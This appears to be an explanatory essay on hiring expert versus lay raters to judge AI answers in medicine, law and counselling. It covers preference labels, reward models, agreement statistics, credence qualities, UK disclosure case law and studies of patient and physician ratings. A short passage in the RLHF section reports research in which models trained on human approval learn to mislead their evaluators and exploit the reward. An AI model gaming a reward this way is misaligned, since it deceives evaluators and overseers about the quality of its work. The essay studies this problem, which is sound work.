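# Expert and lay raters for judging professional answers from AI systems

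## Preference labels, role norms and the two kinds of rater

People now ask AI systems questions that they used to take to a doctor, lawyer, therapist or financial adviser. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of US adults use language models for mental health support. The companies that build these systems hire people to rate the answers. They train new versions on the ratings and collect further ratings to test whether a new version is better than the old one.

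Expert raters have trained in and practise the profession whose role the answer fills, such as a physician rating an answer about a drug. Lay raters lack that training. They may be crowd workers, patients, clients or ordinary users of the product, and they are much easier to find. The two groups do not always prefer the same answer, so anyone who plans or buys ratings has to decide which group's to collect.

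Suppose a woman tells an AI system that she is starting the combined contraceptive pill next week and asks what to expect, and the system produces two answers. The first runs to several paragraphs. It warmly encourages her to plan ahead, describes the nausea and spotting that some women have in the first months, reassures her that these usually settle, and suggests setting a phone alarm. The second covers the same side effects in two sentences, then warns that the pill slightly raises the risk of a blood clot and that she should get urgent care if she has a painful swollen leg, chest pain or sudden breathlessness. A lay rater picks the first answer because it is kinder and looks more thorough, while a physician picks the second because it includes the warning.

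The first answer contains nothing false, but the physician objects to an omission because of the rules of the job. Under *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council (GMC) guidance for doctors in the UK, a doctor discussing benefits and harms should usually include "any risk of serious harm, however unlikely it is to occur". This is a role norm, a standard that binds someone because of the role they fill. A friend who had taken the pill for years could leave out blood clots without breaking any rule. The guidance also requires doctors to be clear about the limits of their knowledge. It recognises that nobody could reasonably list every possible side effect, so doctors, and raters checking an answer against the norm, have to know which risks are serious enough to mention.

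Published studies use the word "expert" loosely. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) calls highly educated in-house staff with several rounds of annotation training the "Expert Group". The two expert annotators in Chi and colleagues' study came from a university's professional counselling programme. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which compares physicians with laypeople, excludes medical students because they would blur the line between the groups. A buyer who reads that a system matches "expert" judgment should find out who the experts were.

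### From a choice to a trained model

Both raters of the pill answers did a pairwise comparison, which some papers call comparative judgment. They read two answers to one question and chose the better one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but usually not the rater's reason. The lay rater's label and the physician's label are therefore identical in the data except for which answer is marked as preferred.

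Developers use such labels to train a system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can respond to a user's question. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

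The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between the two scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the warm answer has a score of 2 and the answer with the warning has a score of 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, that a rater prefers the warm answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. During fitting, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring the warm answer and 1.31 for a label favoring the answer with the warning. Fitting adjusts the scores to minimize the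 total penalty over all labels.

The same arithmetic works in reverse, so the choice of raters affects the fitted score. Suppose that 80% of lay raters and 10% of physicians prefer the warm answer. If a developer collects 90 lay labels and 10 physician labels, the warm answer will win 73 of the 100 comparisons (72 lay choices and one physician's), and its fitted score will be about one point ahead. With 10 lay labels and 90 physician labels, it will win 17 and end up about 1.6 points behind. Only the mix of raters differs between the two datasets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score from pooled comparisons reflects how the developer sampled the raters, and is not a neutral human preference.

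A label also doesn't show what the rater liked about an answer. From the pill comparison alone, a reward model could learn to reward warmth, length, or the absence of anything alarming, and Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known side effects of RLHF. Training then optimizes for whatever the score rewards. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the problem to reward models being fitted to human approval, which lets a system gain from any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. The experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) support this. After the system was trained against a reward, between 71% and 90% of the human evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes in judging its output than they had before.

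Developers use comparisons for testing as well as training. They usually summarize test results with the win rate, the share of comparisons that an answer or a system wins. The warm answer's win rate was 73% in the first dataset and 17% in the second.

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls these yes-or-no criteria "atomic", since the grader judges only whether something is present, not how good it is. A rubric for the pill question might give eight points for naming blood clots as a risk and two for describing the early side effects. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. In the basic form that Lambert describes, the judge receives written instructions, the question and two answers,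 and outputs a verdict. An LLM judge can also mark the criteria of a rubric.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare raters with each other, or a judge with a rater, by measuring how closely their verdicts match. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. This rate is misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other.

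Take two raters who each go through 100 rubric criteria. Each marks 80 of them "met", and they give the same mark on 80. Raters who marked at random at these rates would both write "met" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the criteria and both write "not met" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

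kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret through disagreement. The rubric raters disagree on 20% of criteria where chance would produce 32%, so their disagreement is a little over a third lower than chance would produce. In the researchers' worked example, two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17 (85%), and kappa is 0.69. Their raw agreement is five points higher than the rubric raters', but their kappa is nearly double because their verdicts split more evenly, so chance alone would produce only 52% agreement.

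For pairwise comparisons, chance agreement is 50% if the answers appear in random order and the raters don't favor the left or right one. An agreement rate of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6, so it is a much better result here than on the rubric criteria above.

Studies that grade with rubrics often report macro F1 instead. For each class, "met" and "not met", F1 is the number of items that both raters put in the class, divided by the average number that each put there. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the example, both raters wrote "met" on 70 criteria and "not met" on 10, so F1 is 70/80 = 0.875 for "met" and 10/20 = 0.5 for "not met", and macro F1 is 0.69. Random marking at the same rates would give 0.5, so a macro F1 of 0.69 shows less agreement than it may seem to.

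*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with rubric grading, uses macro F1 because plain accuracy misleads when most criteria fall in one class. For example, an LLM judge that marked every criterion "met" would agree with either of the two raters 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0, its F1 on "not met" would be 0, and its macro F1 would be 0.44.

All of these numbers measure whether two verdicts match, so two lay raters who both overlook a missing warning about blood clots agree perfectly. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, computes macro F1 with the physicians' decision as the target and the grader's as the prediction, but swapping the two would give the same result.

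### Not seeing a fault, and weighing it differently

Some disagreement has little to do with the kind of rater. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, since the question may be ambiguous, the instructions may be unclear, or the raters may differ in background or make mistakes. Mistakes are probably the smaller part. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. A planner whose lay and expert raters disagree should check the instructions before attributing the difference to training.

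Even when the instructions are sound, a lay rater and a professional can disagree for two reasons. The lay rater may not see the fault, or both may see it and understand what could follow from it but care about it to different degrees. In the pill example, the lay rater would give the same label whether she didn't know that blood clots can kill and took the warning for the small print that comes with every medicine, or knew about clots but thought a calm answer would do more good for someone nervous about starting.

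Omissions are especially easy to miss, because the rater has to know what ought to be there. In the pill comparison, the second answer included the warning that the first left out. If both had left it out, nothing on the page would have alerted a lay rater. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives a real example. Its experimenters cut off the latter half of a user's message, leaving only a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed plan without acknowledging that key clinical information might be missing. The plan looks thorough to a reader without clinical training, but a clinician is more likely to notice the questions that GPT-5.5 didn't ask. Clinicians can miss omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a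 quarter to a third of the errors and omissions that the researchers had planted.

Chi and colleagues built a rating scheme that separates missing a behaviour from scoring it leniently. They studied replies to people who write about their distress, and one behaviour they looked for was endorsement, where a reply agrees with the writer's own account of who is to blame or what caused the trouble. For each behaviour, raters first marked whether it was present and then scored its strength from 1 to 4. Lay raters, voting in groups of about three, found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. This 60% is a rough figure, because the sample is small and the trained annotators often disagreed with each other about endorsement. It still measures whether lay raters noticed endorsement, not whether they approved of it. A lay rater who thinks the writer deserves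 some agreement can mark endorsement as present and give the reply full marks for helpfulness, and Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement is sometimes the right response.

The clearest evidence on how raters weigh the faults they notice comes from professionals. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on qualities that included harmlessness and accuracy. A clinician who prefers the answer they scored lower on safety has noticed its fault, at least well enough to score it. In a substantial share of comparisons, the preferred answer had no safety advantage over the rejected one. Length, clarity and completeness together explained the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The first finding includes pairs with equal safety scores, where the clinician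 had to choose on some other ground, so it is weaker than it looks. The paper also counts completeness as a surface feature, which is odd in medicine, where an incomplete answer can be dangerous. Even so, clinicians' preference labels can evidently reflect much besides their view of the risk.

A planner can separate the two reasons in a small pilot by telling lay raters about the fault and asking them to choose again. Raters who switch had not seen the fault, and a short briefing or a professional's note on each answer may be enough for them. Adding more lay raters helps little, because people who lack the same knowledge make the same mistake and a majority vote preserves it. Raters who keep their choice weigh the fault differently from the professional, and more information will not change their minds. The GMC's guidance gives a reason to side with the physician on the missing clot warning.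 No such rule covers whether the first answer was comforting, and a woman about to start the pill may be the better judge of that.

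## Deciding which qualities of an answer need a professional to judge them

A preference label combines everything a rater noticed about two answers. The lay rater and the physician who compared the pill answers were judging the tone, the clarity, the account of early side effects and the missing clot warning all at once, and neither is the better judge of all four. A planner who lists such qualities separately can decide who is able to judge each one.

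### Qualities that a buyer cannot check

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, the economists Darby and Karni (1973) used the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use without further, costly information. Their example is the removal of an appendix, which is worth doing only if the organ is diseased. A patient whose healthy appendix was removed also recovers, and may well be grateful, so recovery doesn't show whether the operation was needed. Other qualities are easier to judge. Shoppers can see the colour of a coat before they buy it, and diners know after one meal whether they like a restaurant.

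Economists now call a service a credence good when qualities of this kind dominate it, as in medical treatment, legal advice and car repair. The original term is more useful for planning an evaluation, because one service can have qualities of every kind. The appendix patient can't tell whether she needed the operation, but she knows whether the surgeon listened to her. The "fraud" in the title refers to the risk that an expert who also sells the remedy will exaggerate the problem. The same concern applies when a lawyer rates an answer that tells people to consult a lawyer.

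Wills are an extreme case, since a badly drafted one usually causes trouble after the only person who knew what it was meant to do has died. The Legal Services Consumer Panel (2012), which represents clients in the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, reported that 84% of recent users were happy with the quality of their will. Expert assessors failed one in five of the wills prepared by solicitors and will-writers. The two figures probably come from different sets of wills, so they don't show how many happy customers had a bad one. Women who read the pill answer without the warning would be similarly satisfied, because most of them will never have a clot and so will never find out that anything was missing.

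### Sorting the qualities

The planner first needs a list. One way to get it is to have a professional and someone who might really ask the question read a dozen sample answers and write down everything they would hold for or against each one. Vague entries need splitting. "Complete" could mean that the answer dealt with everything the user asked, or that it included everything the user ought to have been told, and only the first is visible to a lay reader. Each quality then goes through three questions:

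1. Can the person who asked settle this from the answer and her knowledge of her own life? If so, lay raters should judge it.
2. If she can't, could a trained person settle it by checking a fact or applying an established rule? If so, it needs an expert rater.
3. Would people who knew all the facts and rules still disagree? If so, the quality is contested, and collecting more labels from either group won't settle it.

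Lay raters should judge whether an answer is clear, respects the user and fits her aims, and they would be the better choice even if physicians cost nothing. A physician already knows what "spotting" means, so she is less likely to notice that a reader might not. Not every lay rater can judge fit well, because a crowd worker who would never take the pill has to guess at the aims of a woman who might. The planner should recruit people in the user's position to judge fit.

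Raters need professional training to judge whether an answer is accurate, omits risks, respects the limits of the adviser's competence and meets duties to third parties. They need some knowledge of what could go wrong to recognise that a question is beyond what an adviser can safely handle. Duties to third parties are also easy to forget because a rater who imagines herself as the user has no reason to consider anyone else, such as other road users when a driver asks about his seizures.

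How much an answer should disclose and how firmly it should advise are among the contested qualities. Two physicians can agree on all the facts about blood clots and still differ over whether to give a nervous woman the figures or press her to consider another method of contraception. The developer has to choose a policy on both, write it down and have raters apply it. Otherwise each rater will apply their own, and the reward model will learn a mixture of them.

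Sullivan (2011) makes a similar division in *Quality in legal services*, a literature review for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulation in England and Wales. She separates technical competence, service competence and the utility of advice, and describes utility as often overlooked. Utility falls into both groups, since the client knows what she is trying to achieve and the lawyer knows which steps would achieve it.

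### What patients and clients noticed

In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) studied 236 vulnerable older patients in two American managed care organisations. The patients rated their overall care and described how well their doctors communicated. The researchers separately used medical records and interviews to score the care on 207 indicators of good practice for 22 conditions. Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings, but technical quality had no significant association with the ratings. According to RAND's summary of the study (2006), the average rating was 9 out of 10, while the records showed that patients had received recommended care 55% of the time. A sample of 236 could miss a weak association, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for younger patients or other kinds of insurance.

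A larger study, *The relationship between patients' perception of care and measures of hospital quality* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010), found more agreement between patients' ratings and technical quality. It compared patient surveys with technical measures across 927 hospitals and found correlations between 0.15 and 0.63. The agreement may be higher because the study compared whole hospitals, and averaging over many patients cancels out individual quirks. A well-run hospital may also treat people both correctly and kindly, so its ratings can be high even if no patient recognises correct treatment. In the same way, a large pool of lay ratings might rank two AI systems correctly because the more accurate one also writes more clearly. The same ratings could still be useless for finding the answers that leave out a serious risk.

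Legal clients show the same split. In *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) studied 143 organisations that gave state-funded legal advice in England and Wales between 1997 and 1999. Of these, 43 were not-for-profit agencies staffed mostly by non-lawyers, and nearly all the others were solicitors' firms. The researchers posted a survey to 3,052 clients, got 867 usable replies, and had experienced solicitors mark 718 case files on a five-point scale.

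| | Solicitors | Nonlawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients rating the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Clients rating the service poor or very poor | 13% | 8% |
| Files that reviewers marked below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |
| Files that reviewers marked excellent | 3% | 13% |

Clients and reviewers both rated the nonlawyers above the solicitors, so the clients ranked the two groups correctly. But the reviewers found substandard work in a quarter of the files. That is about twice the share of solicitors' clients who were dissatisfied, and three times the share of nonlawyers' clients. The comparison is rough because the response rate was low and the samples were separate. Moorhead and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clients' views reveal very little about whether the advice was correct.

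In *An Anatomy of Access*, a mystery-client study by Moorhead and Sherr (2002), trained people posed as clients at 294 advice providers, each time with a problem outside the provider's specialism. According to Sullivan, about 74% of these model clients felt they had been given clear advice on how to proceed. Practitioners then reviewed the clients' reports. About 18% of visits had ended in advice rather than directions to someone else, and in two-thirds of those the practitioners thought the adviser should have sent the client elsewhere. The advice appeared to damage the client's interests in about 40% of the visits that ended in advice, or 7% of all visits. The 74% seems to cover all visits and the 40% only those that ended in advice, so the figures don't show how many of the badly advised clients thought their advice was clear. The method is still worth copying because the model clients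 reported how they were treated and what they were told, and the practitioners judged the advice.

Satisfaction also depends on how the adviser handles the client. Moorhead and colleagues thought it unlikely that a lawyer could stay disengaged while appearing attentive. Melville, Stephen and colleagues (2012), in *He did everything he possibly could for me…*, disagreed after interviewing 30 people who had pursued medical negligence claims and reading their files. They found the lawyers highly successful at deflecting clients' dissatisfaction onto others in the system. All 30 were clients of one firm, which had helped to choose them, so the study provides little evidence of how common this is. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a satisfaction score measures anything except satisfaction, particularly when a developer trains a system to raise it.

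### How the courts divided the decision

UK courts have had to rule on which medical decisions belong to the doctor and which to the patient. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), John Bolam had fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, after his doctors neither gave him a muscle relaxant nor warned him of the risk. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. For decades, English courts applied much the same test to what doctors told their patients.

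The UK Supreme Court changed the rule on disclosing risks to patients in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk. The obstetrician thought the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small, and believed that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

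That left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that this is a matter of professional judgment. A doctor needn't mention a treatment she considers unreasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. Neil McCulloch had died of a heart condition after a cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him. She saw no need for them because he was not in pain when she examined him.

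Doctors therefore decide which options are reasonable, while the significance of each option's risks depends on the patient's position. A planner should likewise use both professional and lay raters to judge omitted risks. A professional has to list the risks, with their frequency and severity, because a lay rater may not know that they exist. People in the user's position can then mark which ones would have affected their decision. Their answers are only evidence, since the legal test concerns a reasonable person and a judge applies it. The court judgments also bind doctors, not AI systems, so a planner can borrow their division of labour but not a legal duty. They give less help with how firmly to recommend one option over another.

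### Why a system should meet professional norms at all

The courts could take it for granted that a doctor has a doctor's duties. For AI systems someone has to argue the point, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) do so in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their target is the view that a system behaves well when it satisfies people's preferences. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

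1. A preference is a thin record of what someone values. Health and honesty give people reasons for choosing, and a bare choice leaves the reasons out.
2. The standard theory of rational choice has nothing to offer on which preferences are acceptable, so a preference that would hurt somebody else counts like any other.
3. People's values differ and conflict, and a single score cannot represent them all.
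4. People already judge those who fill a role by standards for that role, which don't change with what one client happens to want.
5. An AI system should therefore meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

The pill comparison illustrates the first two steps. The label doesn't include the lay rater's reason, and a preference she formed without knowing about clots is a poor guide to what she would want if she knew. Someone could accept both steps but reject the conclusion, proposing that developers inform the raters and then follow their preferences. This may work for some faults, and the pilot that briefs lay raters is designed to find out. But a professional has to provide the briefing on credence qualities, so it still depends on expert judgment. Even a fully informed user may also not care about harm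 to strangers.

The step from roles to standards is weaker, because it isn't obvious which role an AI system fills. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the example of a general-purpose assistant, a job without settled norms. A doctor's duties are meant for someone who can examine the patient and who answers to a regulator. A planner who hires physicians as raters is assuming that the system's job is close enough to a doctor's for those duties to apply.

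Another objection is that professional norms protect the profession. Telling a client to see a lawyer shields the adviser from blame and brings work to other lawyers, while the client spends time and money. A lawyer might rate that advice highly without noticing that it serves lawyers' interests, and dietitians and psychologists also tend to like answers that refer people on. Moorhead and colleagues describe professions as holding a form of cartel in return for a promise of quality, but their study of solicitors' files found little support for that promise. In Montgomery's case, medical experts had defended the obstetrician's silence as reasonable practice.

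If everyone with a stake has to agree on the standards, a profession must explain whom a norm protects and from what, because holding the norm is not enough to make it count. The duty to warn about blood clots passes this test easily. So does "refer when the problem exceeds the adviser's competence", since some of the model clients got damaging advice from people who should have referred them elsewhere. "Always see a lawyer" fails. Courts apply a similar test. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge may reject professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

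A referral also does not fulfil the duty by itself. Moorhead and Sherr estimated that 35–40% of model clients were directed to a less appropriate provider than they could have been, and 12% of visits ran into severe access problems. No adviser made an appointment for any of the model clients. A rater should therefore check whether a referral identifies the right kind of help, gives the reason it is needed and includes what to do in the meantime. A professional can judge whether the problem needs another adviser, and a lay rater can judge whether she could act on the referral.

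Professionals can also mark down their own profession's work. The reviewers who gave the nonlawyers more top marks were all solicitors. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reported that a panel that included solicitors assessed 101 wills without knowing who had drafted them. According to the Legal Services Board, one in five of the solicitors' wills failed, the same rate as for independent will-writers. But these were careful exercises. Moorhead and colleagues chose seven reviewers from 170 applicants, looked for experience in both sectors and trained them on written criteria. A buyer who only recruits qualified lawyers shouldn't expect the same detachment, and should at least hide which system wrote each answer.

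### A parent asks for antibiotics

Suppose a parent writes that her four-year-old has a virus, has been feverish and miserable for three days, and needs antibiotics. Antibiotics don't work on viruses. They can cause diarrhoea and rashes, and every unnecessary course adds to resistance, which makes later infections harder to treat. The sorting gives this plan.

| Quality | Who judges it | What to ask |
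|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Parents | Would I know what to do tonight? |
| Respect | Parents | Does the answer treat my worry as reasonable? |
| Fit with aims | Parents | Does it help with what I need, such as getting the child to sleep? |
| Accuracy | Clinicians | Is it right about what antibiotics do and how such illnesses usually run? |
| Omitted risks | Clinicians, then parents | Are the signs that need urgent care there, such as trouble breathing, unusual drowsiness or a rash that doesn't fade under pressure? Would the other risks matter to me? |
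| Limits of competence | Clinicians | Does it take account of the fact that nobody may have examined the child? |
| Duties to third parties | Clinicians | Does it encourage a prescription that would add to resistance for no benefit? |
| Disclosure and firmness | Written policy, applied by both | Does the answer follow the policy? |

A parent is most likely to skip the row on limits of competence. The message says that the child has a virus, but a doctor may have diagnosed it yesterday or the parent may have guessed. A clinician will want to know which, because if it was a guess, an answer that confidently rules out antibiotics could be as dangerous as one that recommends them.

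Under *McCulloch*, doctors decide whether antibiotics are a reasonable treatment, so an answer need not present them as an option for a plain viral illness. When a bacterial infection is possible, a doctor sometimes gives a prescription for the parent to use only if the child doesn't improve. Clinicians also decide whether that is reasonable here. If they say it is, then under *Montgomery* the parent's position matters in deciding which of its risks she should hear about.

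The policy might require the answer to say once, plainly, that antibiotics won't help a viral infection, and to explain why without lecturing. It is harder to decide whether the answer should mention antibiotic resistance. Clinicians have good reasons to refuse to encourage the prescription, but the parent of a sick child may not need a paragraph on public health, and some parents would be more persuaded by the risk of diarrhoea. Parents, family doctors and people who work on resistance all have a claim to be consulted before the developer settles this part of the policy.

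## What lay and expert raters disagree about in medicine and counselling

The antibiotics plan has clinicians judge accuracy, missing risks and competence, on the assumption that a parent can't. Several research teams have tested something close to that assumption by having health professionals and people without health training rate the same AI answers. Most of their studies are small, and some don't ask the two groups the same question. If lay raters trust an answer that physicians mark as inaccurate, they may have missed the error, or they may trust the answer for another reason, such as how clear and kind it was.

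### Medical answers with many errors

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked lay readers whether medical answers were valid. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments, each with about 100 online participants, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 of the doctors' answers.

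In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece. They didn't know who had written the answers, and they imagined that they had asked the questions themselves.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
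| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to act on them. They probably missed the faults in the AI answers. Calling an answer valid means claiming that it is true, so these readers weren't accepting less accuracy for a more pleasant tone.

One printed example shows how hard the task was. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who has never heard of the condition can't check either answer, and GPT-3's sounds suitably cautious.

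The readers had some sense of quality, calling 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They may also have rated the doctors' answers lower because of the writing. They found these answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, and some of the doctors' printed answers contain typing errors.

The physicians' side of the comparison is weaker than the paper's title suggests. "Low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", so it covered doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The physicians also knew that they were grading a machine. Shekar and colleagues checked how much this mattered. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source of every answer, scored the AI answers well below the doctors' answers for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference between the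 two. Lay readers who gave AI and doctors' answers similar ratings were therefore closer to the physicians who didn't know the sources. Anyone comparing lay and expert ratings should hide the source from both groups, because otherwise a disagreement caused by experts' dislike of AI can be mistaken for lay raters' ignorance.

Ye and colleagues (2024) asked patients and rheumatologists, who specialise in joint and autoimmune disease, to choose between pairs of answers to 30 questions from the "Ask The Rheumatologist" page of a Canadian website. In each pair, one answer came from a specialist on the site and the other from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. The raters did not know that AI had written any of the answers. According to The Medical Republic's *Rheuma patients fail to spot the bot*, 17 patients read ten pairs each and preferred the AI answer 45% of the time, while four rheumatologists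 read all 30 pairs and preferred it 15% of the time.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the rheumatologists gave the AI answers 6.48 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 9.08. The researchers didn't ask patients about accuracy, but found no relationship between the rheumatologists' accuracy scores and the patients' preferences. Patients and rheumatologists gave the AI answers nearly the same score for readability (7.90 and 7.85), but patients scored them higher for comprehensiveness (7.12 and 5.52). The AI answers averaged 69 words and the doctors' answers 99, and patients would need a rheumatologist's knowledge to tell what the shorter answers should have covered.

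Few patients would knowingly choose worse advice about their own illness, so most of this gap, too, probably comes from patients missing faults in the answers. Some of it may come from the rheumatologists' attitudes to AI. When the researchers revealed at the end that each pair contained one AI answer, the rheumatologists identified it 97% of the time and the patients 49%. If the rheumatologists had suspected which answers were AI-written while rating them, they may have marked those answers down, as Shekar and colleagues' physicians did. Patients also had much less chance to agree with one another, because each read only a third of the pairs.

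### Medical answers with few errors

Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, found almost no gap between patients and rheumatologists. They asked German patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four autoimmune diseases, including lupus. They collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the AI-written overview at the top of Google Search results. Twenty patients, five for each disease, and five rheumatologists ranked the four answers to each question from best to worst without knowing which system wrote them.

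Patients ranked Gemini's answer first 59% of the time and rheumatologists 63%. Patients ranked Google's last 55% of the time and rheumatologists 57%. Google gave no answer to eight of the 80 questions, and the researchers ranked it last on those, which partly explains its low rankings.

The answers in this study had few faults for patients to miss. The rheumatologists' average scores for medical correctness ranged from 1.23 to 1.98 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate). Their scores for the four systems differed mainly on empathy, ease of understanding and overall impression, which patients can judge as well as rheumatologists can. The patients were also better prepared than most lay raters. Half had lived with their disease for more than four and a half years, and 85% scored high on a questionnaire about using health information online.

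Raters can agree about which system is best and still disagree about single answers. Kremer and colleagues measured agreement on single answers with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters. An ICC of 0 means that the ratings carry no information about the answers, and 1 means that the raters match perfectly. The ICC for a single patient ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 across the four diseases, and for a single rheumatologist it was 0.11. Some disagreement is natural when raters have to rank answers that are all good. But if two rheumatologists barely agree on how to rank the answers to a question, a patient can't be expected to agree with either, so the agreement among professionals limits what any comparison with lay raters can show.

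The rheumatologists also had no written standard for many of the questions. Kremer and colleagues checked patients' questions about three of the diseases against the current European treatment guidelines, which left between 40% and 55% of the questions unanswered. The guidelines did not fully answer any of the questions about family planning, psychological strain and daily life. A physician's preference on such a question may draw on experience, but it doesn't apply a role norm, and the patient has a strong claim to judge the answer herself.

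Kremer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forte and colleagues in which rheumatology patients often preferred ChatGPT-4's answers to rheumatologists' answers, and the AI's answers were accurate. If both answers are right, choosing the more readable one is sensible, and a physician who chooses the other hasn't necessarily seen anything the patient missed.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* falls between Ye's study and Kremer's, and it is very small. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated 90 answers, one each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training, and their fields included radiology and anaesthetics. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average, seven were women, and nine lived in Europe. Neither group knew which system had written each answer.

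The physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, and the gaps were wider for completeness (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98). The researchers describe the lay ratings as uniformly favourable, with little separation between systems. This is fair for trust, where the laypeople gave ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91, but not for whether an answer gave clear steps to take. There they gave ChatGPT 4.36, Claude 3.87 and Gemini 3.65, the same order as the physicians' ratings and a wider spread than the physicians' accuracy scores. They reversed the order for ease of understanding, with Gemini first.

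The laypeople noticed that ChatGPT's answers contained more and were harder to read, but this hardly affected their trust. Their similar trust scores for all three systems may mean that they missed inaccuracies, or that they thought all three were good enough. The physicians' scores were also mostly above the middle of the scale, which fits the second explanation. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the physicians rated accuracy and harm while the laypeople rated trust, clarity and usefulness. Even when averaged across each panel, the ratings were only moderately reliable, with an ICC of 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the laypeople.

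The gap between lay and expert ratings seems to shrink as answers improve. It was wide for Bing Chat, whose answers rheumatologists found inaccurate, and nearly absent for systems from 2025, whose answers they found correct. The questions, raters and methods also differed between these studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

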